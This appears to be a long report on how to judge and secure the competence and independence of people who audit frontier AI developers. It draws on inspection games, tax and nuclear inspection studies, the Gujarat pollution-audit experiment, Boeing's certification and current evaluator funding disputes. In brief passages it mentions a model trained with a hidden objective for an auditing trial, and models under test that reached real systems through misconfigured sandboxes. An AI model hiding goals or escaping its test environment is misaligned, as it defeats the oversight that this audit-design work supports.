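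Inspection games are mathematical models of inspections in which the inspected party acts strategically. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes them from quality control on this basis. The field grew out of arms control in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) includes auditing and environmental surveillance among its later applications.

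In a simple version by Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, the inspected party gains d if it breaks the rule undetected, loses b if the inspector catches it, and gets nothing extra if it complies. If the inspector misses a violation with probability β, breaking the rule brings an average of βd − (1 − β)b. A party that cares only about this average complies when it is negative, which means when:

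β < b / (b + d)

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping a safety test to release a model early. With the experienced auditor, who misses 25% of problems, a loss of about $17 million if caught is enough to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. With the lightly trained auditor, who misses 64%, the loss would have to be about $87 million. Heavier penalties can therefore partly make up for weaker auditors when violations are deliberate, but they do much less about faults the developer has not noticed.

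When inspections can raise false alarms, steady compliance is no longer an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. If the developer always complied, inspections could produce only false alarms, so an inspector who was free to choose would stop inspecting. The developer would then have a reason to cheat. Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector to announce, credibly, that inspections will always take place. Because a stricter inspector misses less but raises more false alarms, the inspector also sets the false-alarm rate just high enough that the developer gains nothing by cheating. For an AI audit, this suggests a binding commitment to audit every release, however many clean reports came before, and some tolerance for false alarms. The auditor should keep its choice of records secret until it asks for them.

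Avenhaus also applied the theory to ticket inspectors on public transport in Munich. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, whereas in Avenhaus's model the fines should roughly cover the cost. He suggests that habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before they can check any tickets. A developer that has learned which files auditors always request has the same advantage.

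Random selection takes that advantage away, but it doesn't have to be uniform. Drawing on work on arms control, Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put the most effort where violations are most profitable, which is also where violations concentrate. An auditor could sample more heavily from releases a developer made under pressure from a competitor than from the rest.

### Estimating what inspectors missed

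All of these calculations need a value for q, which past audit reports do not supply because they list only the problems auditors found. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a method called detection-controlled estimation to infer the problems they missed.

Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied it to US tax returns from 1982 and 1985. One equation describes how much income a taxpayer hides, depending on things such as income, tax rate and type of business. A second describes what fraction the tax examiner detects, depending on the examiner's grade, the complexity of the return and, for those with enough cases, who the examiner is. A return on which the examiner found nothing could be honest or could contain evasion that the examiner missed, so its probability is:

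P(no evasion) + P(evasion) × P(not detected)

The method then searches for the values in both equations that make the actual pattern of findings most probable.

Differences between inspectors can show how well they detect violations relative to each other. If two inspectors visit similar sites, and one reports violations at 30% of them and the other at 15%, then the second finds violations at half the rate of the first, assuming neither raises false alarms. But this comparison can't show how good the first inspector is, because the true violation rate could be 30%, in which case the first inspector finds every violation, or 60%, in which case the first finds half. Estimating absolute detection rates requires further statistical assumptions, and Feinstein urges caution about his absolute rates for this kind of reason.

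With that caveat, Feinstein estimated that the average examiner detected about half of the hidden income in both years. For 1985, he estimated total evasion at 1.96 times the detected amount, give or take 0.49. Detection rates also varied widely among the 43 examiners in each year who had handled at least 15 of the returns. Differences in detection explained at least as much of the variation in findings as differences between taxpayers did. Feinstein assumed that examiners never report evasion that did not happen, so he could not tell an overzealous examiner from a skilled one.

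These were professional examiners working with numbers and an established tax code. A commissioner should probably want evidence before assuming that someone auditing an AI developer recognises 90% of faults.

Feinstein (1989) had applied the approach earlier to nuclear safety in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, analysing more than a thousand NRC inspections of commercial reactors. His model allowed for violations that inspectors missed and violations that lasted from one inspection to the next. He used it to rank plants by their tendency to break rules, compare detection rates among inspectors, and study how undetected violations relate to abnormal occurrences.

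*Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, by Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, reports that Feinstein found significant variation among individual Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors, and also among the workplace safety inspectors he studied in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). A plant with few recorded violations may therefore be safe, or its inspector may miss a lot. The same doubt applies to ranking AI developers by the number of problems their auditors reported.

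Macher and colleagues found a similar spread in more than 14,000 inspections of drug factories by the US Food and Drug Administration. With other factors held equal, some investigators were 30% more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others were 20% less likely. Part of the difference was associated with training and experience. Sanctions are an imperfect measure of detection, because a lenient investigator may see a fault and let it pass.

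The same ambiguity affects a cruder method, comparing two inspectors' reports on the same site. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* describes how an anti-nuclear group compared the NRC's public reports with an industry institute's confidential ones. The NRC's reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings the institute had identified, even though NRC inspectors had access to the institute's findings. Some of the omissions may have been deliberate. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that NRC staff must use professional judgement to decide whether a concern counts as a finding.

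Detection-controlled estimation needs many inspections of comparable subjects by several inspectors. Frontier AI developers are too few, and their practices too different, to supply these. The method could work on a smaller scale inside one developer, if a commissioner assigned several hundred approval records at random among a handful of auditors and compared how many faults each reported. That would show which auditors find more faults, provided someone also checked for false alarms. It would not reveal faults that none of the auditors can recognise, so the commissioner would also have to plant known faults in the records or have a more capable auditor repeat part of the work.

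## Testing whether the auditors are competent

Testing auditors on faults the examiner already knows about is a more direct way to find out how many they will recognise than looking at their training and experience. People who commission audits usually hear about training and experience when they ask this question. Research on factory, drug and food inspectors suggests that both matter, but most of it counts the problems inspectors reported without establishing which were real.

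### Training and experience in factory audits

The best direct evidence on training comes from social auditors, who check working conditions at the factories that supply large brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors used a common checklist covering areas such as child labour, working hours, minimum wages and fire safety, and recorded whether the factory violated each item. They reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

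A well-trained team might report more violations simply because the company sends it to worse factories. Short and colleagues therefore compared audits of the same factory by different teams. They also controlled for team size, who paid for the audit, whether the factory knew the date in advance, and how many times it had been audited before. The company told them it assigned auditors by language, availability, and whether the team had a qualified leader, so it probably did not systematically send its best-trained auditors to the worst factories.

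Audit teams reported 0.14 more violations on average for each extra course in auditing skills that their best-trained member had taken. These courses taught skills such as interpreting a country's labour laws and spotting a doctored payroll. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses would report about one more violation per audit, or roughly 15% more, than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Short and colleagues found no evidence that a postgraduate degree, training in the rules of a particular certification scheme, or training in a brand's own standards made a difference.

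Experience seems to have mattered more. Teams reported more violations the longer their longest-serving member had been with the company, though each further year added less. The published coefficients imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years' service would report roughly a fifth more violations than a team whose longest-serving member had one year, and that the increase stops after about nine years. Managers of social auditors said that auditors learn techniques with experience, such as how to tell that a factory uses child labour when no children are there on the day of the audit.

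The make-up of a team also affected how many violations it reported. Mixed teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams, and all-female teams reported 6% more. This may be because most workers in these factories are women, and auditors said these workers talk more openly to other women. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations. Jin and Lee found a larger drop among Florida's restaurant inspectors.

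These figures describe people the company had already hired and trained, nearly all of them graduates, so they are weak evidence about people with no relevant training. Short and colleagues also say they could not rule out unmeasured differences between teams, and they call for randomised experiments.

Few clients use such findings. Brands that hire social auditors told Short and colleagues that they choose the audit firm carefully but let the firm choose the people. Most audit firms could accommodate a client's preferences about who was on the team, but very few clients expressed any. Someone commissioning an AI audit can ask who will do the work and what each person has audited before, and write the answers into the contract.

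### Why more findings may not mean a better audit

The number of violations reported is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because it also rises when auditors raise false alarms or report small faults that a colleague would have let pass. Short and colleagues had no independent record of the actual violations at each factory. Their measure also counts a poorly stocked first-aid box the same as a locked emergency exit.

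Experience can raise or lower the number of findings an auditor reports. Short and colleagues cite older research on government inspectors, which found that newcomers tended to follow the rules strictly and report every violation because they lacked the confidence to judge which ones were dangerous. Veterans let more minor violations go, so a simple count of findings would make the newcomers look better.

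Macher and colleagues studied US drug-factory inspections, and their results show how misleading such a count could be. They looked at how likely investigators were to report the most serious kind of finding, which obliges the factory to respond. Investigators who had taken a course on sterilisation were about 26 percentage points more likely to report one. Those who had taken a course on active ingredients were about 33 points less likely, and those who had taken one on pre-approval inspections were about 22 points less likely, though the evidence for the last effect is weak.

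A course might reduce serious findings by teaching investigators to excuse real problems, or by teaching them enough chemistry to stop objecting to harmless conditions. We can't tell which from the inspection data. A manager who judged training by the number of findings would cancel two of these three courses, perhaps including the one that prevented the most false alarms.

Recent practice also made investigators more likely to report a serious finding. Those who had carried out ten inspections in the previous 12 months were about 20 percentage points more likely to do so than those who had carried out five. Inspections one to two years earlier generally made no difference, and Macher and colleagues suggest that investigators forget part of what they learn. If AI auditors forget in the same way, someone who waits a year between taking a course and doing a first audit may need to practise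 again beforehand.

Large differences between inspectors also harm the companies they inspect. Both drug manufacturers and investigators told Macher and colleagues that firms avoid improving their production methods because a new investigator may object to a change when the previous one had accepted the old method. An AI developer could have the same reason to keep a mediocre safeguard that has already passed an audit.

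### Fatigue and scheduling

Even good auditors do not work equally well all day. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, and 5.07% fewer when an inspection might run past the usual end of their shift. At those rates, an inspector's fourth inspection of the day would produce about 9% fewer citations than the first, or about 14% fewer if it might also run late. Ibanez and Toffel checked whether inspectors were scheduling cleaner kitchens for the afternoon and concluded that they were not.

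Each violation at one establishment also raised the number inspectors cited at the next, unrelated establishment by 1.51%. An auditor of AI developers who has just read a careless set of files may likewise read the next set more suspiciously.

The published version of *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* estimates that inspectors could detect 11% more violations if managers eliminated the effects of the daily schedule and doubled the effect of having just inspected a bad establishment. The figure therefore reflects more than fatigue, and the second effect may produce false alarms as well as real findings. In the most cautious scenario in Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, both effects change by only a tenth and detections rise by 1%.

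The practical advice holds despite these doubts. Inspectors told Ibanez and Toffel that managers could limit the number of inspections per day or spread them more evenly, often at no extra cost. Audit managers can do the same with approval records and schedule the most important files at the start of the day. Tests of auditors should also include a late-afternoon session, since scores from the morning, when auditors are fresh, will probably overstate how well they work during an audit.

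### Course hours and certificates

Organisations often describe competence by training time, which varies widely between verification jobs. The times below are approximate and depend on the course provider and the recruit's background.

| Verifier | Typical initial training | What the person then does |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI | About five days, with an exam | Checks a company's management processes against the standard |
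| New US consular officer | About six weeks, mostly in a classroom | Interviews visa applicants, examines their documents and decides, with support from managers and specialists |
| Safeguards inspector at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Several months of introductory courses, then supervised work | Checks countries' declarations about their nuclear material |
| US nuclear plant inspector | Up to about two years of courses, self-study and supervised inspections | Examines how plants operate and whether they follow safety rules |

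A five-day course may be enough for someone who will only check whether a company holds the reviews its own policy requires. Neither that course nor two years of training on reactors would teach someone to recognise a weak hacking test. Nuclear inspectors also spend much of their training on supervised practice, so comparing only hours of instruction would miss much of the difference between the two programmes.

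Training hours measure attendance, and a certificate may show only that the holder could remember a standard on the day of the exam. In the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, training in certification schemes had no visible effect on the number of violations reported, while courses in practical skills had a modest effect. This is consistent with the idea that people need to practise recognising faults, but doesn't prove it.

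A certificate for the audited company can be just as uninformative. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that social auditors certified in 2012 as meeting SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Within weeks, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard plainly forbids. The auditors may have missed the locked exits or ignored them, or the factory may have unlocked them for the visit. A longer course on the wording of SA8000 might not have helped in any of these cases.

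Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting AI auditors in several tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities and an oversight body that could withdraw accreditation. The value of an endorsement would depend on what an auditor had to do to earn it. Even where a law or standard requires auditors to be competent, whoever commissions an audit needs evidence of the competence of the particular people doing the work.

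### Blind trials on known flaws

The nuclear industry has a similar problem with ultrasonic inspectors, who send sound waves into steel components and look for echoes from cracks. Nobody can tell from an inspection report whether the inspector missed a crack, because the crack would be hidden inside the steel. Examiners therefore qualify inspectors on test pieces containing flaws whose positions and sizes the examiners know. The inspector does not know how many flaws there are or where they are, and some sections contain none. To pass, the inspector must find enough of the flaws without reporting too many that do not exist.

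The PISC trials (Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components), which began in the 1970s, helped establish the need for such tests. Teams from several countries examined the same thick steel test pieces, which the organisers then cut open to see what flaws they contained. In the first trials, teams using a standard procedure based on the American engineering code missed many large flaws. Later trials showed that other techniques could find such flaws much more reliably, but that performance still varied widely between teams.

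An inspector could therefore follow an approved procedure correctly and still miss a dangerous crack, and more training in that procedure would not have helped. European examiners commonly deal with this by first testing the procedure and equipment in open trials, where everyone knows where the flaws are, and then testing people in blind ones. AI audits could follow the same order. If a specialist using the audit checklist can't find the faults it is supposed to catch, the commissioner should fix the checklist before testing anyone else on it.

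In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could query the model but not examine its inner workings or training data, did not. The participants were researchers, so the trial is weak evidence of how well lightly trained auditors would do, but it shows that examiners can plant a fault in an AI system and measure whether auditors find it.

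### Building a test with seeded faults

For most audit work, the examiner could test auditors on an invented developer's files, without training a special model. The files would contain some known problems, or seeded faults, among many sound items. A good test also includes sound items that look suspicious, to show which auditors raise false alarms.

| Material | Example of a seeded fault | Example of a sound item that looks wrong |
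|---|---|---|
| Records | The executive signed the test result for an earlier version of the model | The approval seems to come after the release, but only because two systems use different time zones |
| Safety case | The argument relies on a test of a filter that the company has since replaced | One safeguard failed its test, but the company says so and shows that a second safeguard covers the gap |
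| Evaluation results | The model refused to answer because of a filter, and the safety team counted this as inability | The model scored badly even with all its tools, plenty of attempts and careful marking |

Before anyone takes the test, the examiner should write down where each fault is and what a candidate must say to get credit for it. "Something is odd about this record" should earn nothing, because a candidate could write it about every record. Two specialists who did not build the test should then work through it independently, because people who invent a company's files will almost certainly introduce some faults by accident, and the specialists will find many of these.

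The specialists may also disagree about whether an item is faulty. The examiner should normally drop such an item, since it can't be scored fairly without an agreed answer. As a result, the test is much better at measuring whether auditors can check conformity than whether they can judge adequacy. Someone who passes has shown that they can recognise an outdated signature or a badly run evaluation, but not that they can judge whether a safeguard is strong enough to stop a determined attacker.

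#### The pass mark

The table compares two hypothetical tests. The longer one has 60 items, of which 20 contain one fault each and 40 are sound, and candidates must find at least 15 of the faults. In the shorter one, candidates must find four of five faults. The table assumes that a given candidate is equally likely to recognise each fault.

| Share of faults the candidate really recognises | Chance of finding at least 4 of 5 | Chance of finding at least 15 of 20 |
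|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 19% | 2% |
| 70% | 53% | 42% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |

If a test has five faults, nearly one in five candidates who can recognise only half of such faults would pass by luck. With 20 faults, almost none of them would, but 42% of candidates who can recognise 70% of faults would still pass. If 70% is too low for the job, the examiner needs a higher pass mark or more faults.

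A total score can also hide a gap in knowledge. If the 20 faults are of five kinds, with four of each, a candidate who knows nothing about one kind can find the other 16 and pass comfortably. The examiner should also require candidates to find at least two of the four faults of each kind. A candidate who recognises 90% of each kind would meet this condition about 98% of the time.

Comparing candidates' individual answers also shows whether they miss different faults. A commissioner choosing a second auditor should look for someone who finds the faults the first one misses, even if another candidate has a higher total score.

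#### The false-alarm limit

A candidate who objects to everything will find all 20 faults, so the test also needs a limit on false alarms. If the limit is four among the 40 sound items, a candidate who objects to 5% of sound items stays within it about 95% of the time, compared with about 8% of the time for one who objects to 20%.

The right limit on false alarms depends on the audit. Suppose 50 of a developer's 1,000 approval records are faulty. An auditor who reads them all, recognises 90% of the faults and wrongly objects to 5% of the sound records will report 45 real faults and about 48 false ones. This auditor would very probably pass the test, yet more than half of the reported faults would be wrong. The test understates the problem of false alarms because a third of its items are faulty, compared with one in 20 of the real records. If nobody will have time to check the findings, the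 commissioner should set a stricter limit and use more sound items to enforce it.

#### Using the results

The commissioner can use a candidate's test score as the recognition rate in the previous section's formula, but the score is only an estimate. If a candidate finds 18 of 20 faults, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar faults they would recognise runs from about 68% to 99%.

Candidates also search harder when they know someone is testing them. Airports deal with this by occasionally projecting images of weapons onto the X-ray pictures of real bags. With the developer's agreement, an audit manager could plant a few false records in the copies that auditors receive during a real audit. The manager would keep a sealed list of the false records and remove them before anyone wrote the report. At most two people at the developer should know about the planted records, and neither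 should work in the teams under audit.

The test can also show whether a training course works. An audit firm could test a random half of its new staff before the course and the other half afterwards. If both halves score the same, the course has not improved the skills the test measures. This is a small version of the randomised experiment that Short and colleagues call for, and it improves on their data because the examiner knows which findings are right.

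A seeded-fault test loses its value once the answers leak, so examiners will need new versions regularly. The company that sells the training should not also write the test, since it would be tempted to teach the answers. Examiners should try each new version on a few specialists and a few people with no training. If the specialists fail, the faults are probably too obscure or the marking is wrong. If the untrained people pass, the test is too easy to show that anyone is competent.

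### Specialists make mistakes too

Professional AI evaluators should take these tests too. Some of the incidents that developers disclosed between July and September 2026 began in test environments that third-party specialists had misconfigured, which allowed the AI models under test to reach real systems outside. These specialists were experts in testing models and knew far more about AI than a general audit assistant does, but they still made mistakes in isolating the models.

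A competence test for evaluators should cover the test environment as well as the evaluation. The examiner could build a practice environment with no connection to any real network, misconfigure a few settings, and ask the candidate either to approve it or to list what must change before a test can begin. A candidate who designs an excellent hacking test but approves an environment with an open connection should not run that test unsupervised.

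Part of this work suits auditors with limited training. Before an evaluation starts, they can confirm that a second engineer has tried and failed to reach the outside world from inside the environment, and that the record of the attempt refers to the environment now in use. The attempt itself takes technical skill, but the auditor mostly has to insist on seeing the result.

### Automated auditing tools

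Software may help with the shortage of trained people. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever feasible, partly so that others can reproduce them. The case for automation is strong for simple conformity checks. A short program can compare each signature date with the matching release date in a few seconds, applying the same test to every record. If the program reads all the records, sample size no longer matters, but someone must still check that the developer supplied them all.

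Judgement is harder to automate. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers also tried automated auditors on the model with the hidden objective. A single automated investigation found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised the rate to 42%. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so a current tool would probably do better. The result still shows why a commissioner should ask for a tool's detection rate on known faults instead of assuming that it finds what an expert would.

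A tool that flags more possible faults gives the auditor more findings to judge. Suppose it flags a hacking test for allowing the model too few attempts. An auditor who doesn't know why the number of attempts matters can't tell whether this is a serious fault or a false alarm, and may copy the finding into the report unchecked. Training then has to shift from finding faults to checking the ones that software flags, which may be harder.

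The examiner can measure this directly by giving the seeded-fault test to one group of auditors working alone, a similar group working with the tool, and the tool by itself. If the auditors with the tool do worse than the tool alone, they are probably overruling correct findings, and need better training or less freedom to dismiss what the tool reports. If they do no better than the tool, the commissioner is paying for people who add nothing to this part of the audit, though they may still be useful in interviews.

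The supplier of the auditing tool also matters. Anthropic has published tools for auditing models, and the strongest models that could power such a tool come from the companies that most need auditing. A developer that supplies the tool knows what it checks for and may be able to change it during the audit. Even an honest developer may build its own mistakes into the tool. For example, if its safety team thinks it acceptable to test a model with the model's software tools switched off, the team's auditing program is unlikely to flag this as a problem.

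An auditor who has to use the developer's tool should at least stick to one version from the start, run it on the auditor's own computers where possible, and save all of its output. The examiner should test that version on seeded faults that the developer has never seen. A second tool built on another company's model would also help if the two tools miss different faults. Models trained on similar data may miss many of the same faults, so the commissioner should compare the two tools' answers on the seeded faults before treating their agreement as independent evidence.

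## Keeping the auditors independent of the developer

A seeded-fault test shows whether an auditor can find a problem, but not whether the auditor will report it. An auditor may keep quiet because the developer is paying for the audit, might buy more services next year, or employs the auditor's friends. An auditor who finds a fault and omits it issues the same clean report as one who never saw it. Whoever commissions the audit therefore has to check for independence separately from skill.

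### How a competent auditor comes to report too little

The most obvious threat to auditors' independence is being paid by the developer they audit. Suppose an audit firm charges a developer $500,000 and hopes to be hired again next year. A harsh report may cost the firm its next fee, while leaving out a finding does the firm no harm unless someone discovers the omission. The firm therefore has a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

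Letting a developer choose its own auditor would threaten independence even if a government refunded every audit fee. The developer would tend to pick a lenient firm, so firms would gain by being known as lenient. It could also pick an honest firm that is unlikely to notice many faults. In the earlier example, with 30 approval records and a 5% fault rate, replacing the experienced auditor with the lightly trained one raises the developer's chance of a clean report from 25% to 64%.

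An auditor's other business with the developer can be worth far more than the audit. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. In such a firm, pressure on the audit team may come from a colleague in consulting who has never seen the evidence and only wants to keep a good client.

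Familiarity can bias an auditor even when no money is involved. An auditor who used to work with the developer's safety team, or hopes to join it, may accept an explanation that a stranger would check. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, however hard they try. In the factory and restaurant inspections described earlier, inspectors reported fewer violations when they returned to a site, which is consistent with this research, though they may simply have been paying less attention. Koivula and Tlaie add that auditors who come from AI companies may still own shares in them, and usually cannot sell those shares for some time.

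### Whether a poorly trained auditor is easier to steer

There are reasons to expect poorly trained auditors to yield to pressure more easily, though these are arguments rather than empirical findings. A firm whose staff can do only simple checks is easy to replace, so it has more reason to fear losing a client. A junior auditor who half understands a problem will struggle to defend the finding against a confident engineer or a manager who wants it softened. An auditor who needs the developer's staff to explain each record will also tend to adopt their view of which records matter.

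Limited training may help keep auditors independent in some ways. A developer is less likely to offer a job to a general audit assistant than to an expert in testing models, and the assistant probably has fewer friends there. Simple questions, such as whether a signature is missing, also give the developer's engineers less room to persuade the auditor.

Training alone does not keep auditors honest. Many of the pollution auditors that Duflo and colleagues studied in the Indian state of Gujarat reported false readings even though they had relevant degrees.

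### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator.

On paper, the system had strict safeguards. Each four-person team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two members needed a year's experience. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could disqualify an auditor who filed an inaccurate report. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

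Despite all this, regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300 at the time, and paid about 24,000 on average. For a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, a proper audit cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

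In 2009, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 factories to a reformed system, which ran for two years. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit visit. They measured the same pollutants in the same places.
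- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of these factories, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what the colleges measured.

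Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of these readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously clean result. The reform cut the share of these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. On average, auditors under the old system understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between factories). Readings under the reform were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher relative to the back-checks, closing 50% to 70% of that gap.

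Of the 42 audit firms in the first year, 9 worked under both systems, as did 15 of 34 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found the same improvement when they compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so it was not explained by the reform attracting more honest firms. Firms filed truthful reports on factories under the reform while filing false ones on the others, so the false reports did not come from a lack of skill.

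The factories with reformed audits also became cleaner, because the regulator was prepared to act on truthful reports. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for those far above the limit.

### Why the parts of the reform are hard to separate

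Every factory in the reformed group got all the reforms, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or accuracy pay. Accuracy pay began a year after the rest, and Duflo and colleagues find some evidence that it improved results further. That evidence is weaker because no factories in the reformed group went through the second year without accuracy pay.

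They also argue that each part depends on the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get work, and back-checks alone would be a weak deterrent. If auditors were assigned at random but paid too little, they would have to skip measurements. If they were paid more but not back-checked, they could keep the extra money and still take bribes. Research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires supports this last point, finding that higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

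A commissioner who copies only the cheapest part should therefore not expect an 80% fall in false reports. Gujarat had already tried rotating auditors, requiring qualifications and threatening disqualification on their own. These measures did little, because the next auditor in the rotation also wanted the factory's business and the regulator seldom checked whether a report was true.

The results may not carry over fully to AI. The engineering colleges could repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment. A back-checker could likewise recheck signatures and release dates, but two honest specialists may disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. In that case, paying auditors for agreeing with a second specialist would reward them for guessing that specialist's opinion. Paying for accuracy therefore suits conformity checks much better than adequacy judgements.

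### Boeing's delegated certification

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when highly trained inspectors face all four threats at once. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who examine and approve designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, but from 2009 Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers. Boeing therefore chose and paid the people who judged its designs, employed their colleagues, and depended commercially on their decisions.

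Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A US House committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, which the pilot considered catastrophic. Some of the engineers who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the agency.

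The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from November 2016. Of the delegated engineers who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. This suggests that a complaints hotline would have missed many cases. The survey doesn't show how many engineers gave in to pressure, or whether pressure led to any particular decision about MCAS.

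These engineers were Boeing staff, so they were less independent than any outside auditor. Their closest counterpart in AI is a developer's own safety team. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer with some of an employee's access, is more independent as long as someone other than the developer sets their pay, reviews their work and decides their next assignment. Much of that independence is lost if the developer can have an evaluator replaced for being difficult.

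### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would supply embedded evaluators. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

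Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it believes that in the long run "funding should come from pooled or government sources", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. Until such sources exist, it plans to use several evaluators with different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Accenture can also evaluate other developers. Having several clients makes a firm less dependent on any one of them, but a harsh report on one developer could still discourage others from hiring the firm.

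Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. In December 2025 they set up a joint business group to sell and install Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, describes Accenture as the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Accenture therefore earns money by persuading its clients to adopt the models that Faculty will examine. A serious public finding could hurt those sales even if Anthropic accepted it without complaint.

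On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times lists three minimum criteria from the letter:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- The evaluator should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

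Accenture meets the first criterion but appears to fail the second, unless "significant" is read very loosely. The third is harder to judge, because an evaluator whose contract guarantees a fixed fee regardless of its findings may still expect a harsh report to end the relationship. The criterion would be stronger if it also required a fixed term that the developer could not cut short, and required that someone other than the developer decide on renewal.

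The letter came from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. According to NPR, the forum's chair works at Transluce, one of the evaluators that now have contracts with OpenAI. Some of the letter's backers could therefore gain work if its criteria ruled out large consultancies. The criteria may still be right, but they cover commercial ties more thoroughly than the shared donors and personal connections that critics see among non-profit evaluators.

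### The dispute over METR

METR looks much more independent than Accenture if money from developers is the only test. It refuses money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction, according to METR's *Why donate?*. The rule used to be looser, as METR's founder Beth Barnes, writing as elizabethbarnes, said in an undated post that it was open to gifts from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, if these made up less than half of its funding. METR can probably afford the stricter rule now, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

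Critics of METR mostly object to its donors and personal ties. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by writer Kevin Bass that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund foundations that support METR. Protos did not check the claim. Moskovitz said the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass named, said the shares did not go to his organisation.

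Even if Bass is right about the money, it would soften a report only if the donors wanted lenient findings, METR knew this, and METR feared losing their support. Donors who give because they think AI is dangerous might prefer alarming findings, which would lead to false alarms instead of missed problems. METR has publicly found Anthropic's evidence on automated research insufficient, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do, but this one example doesn't show what METR left out of other reports.

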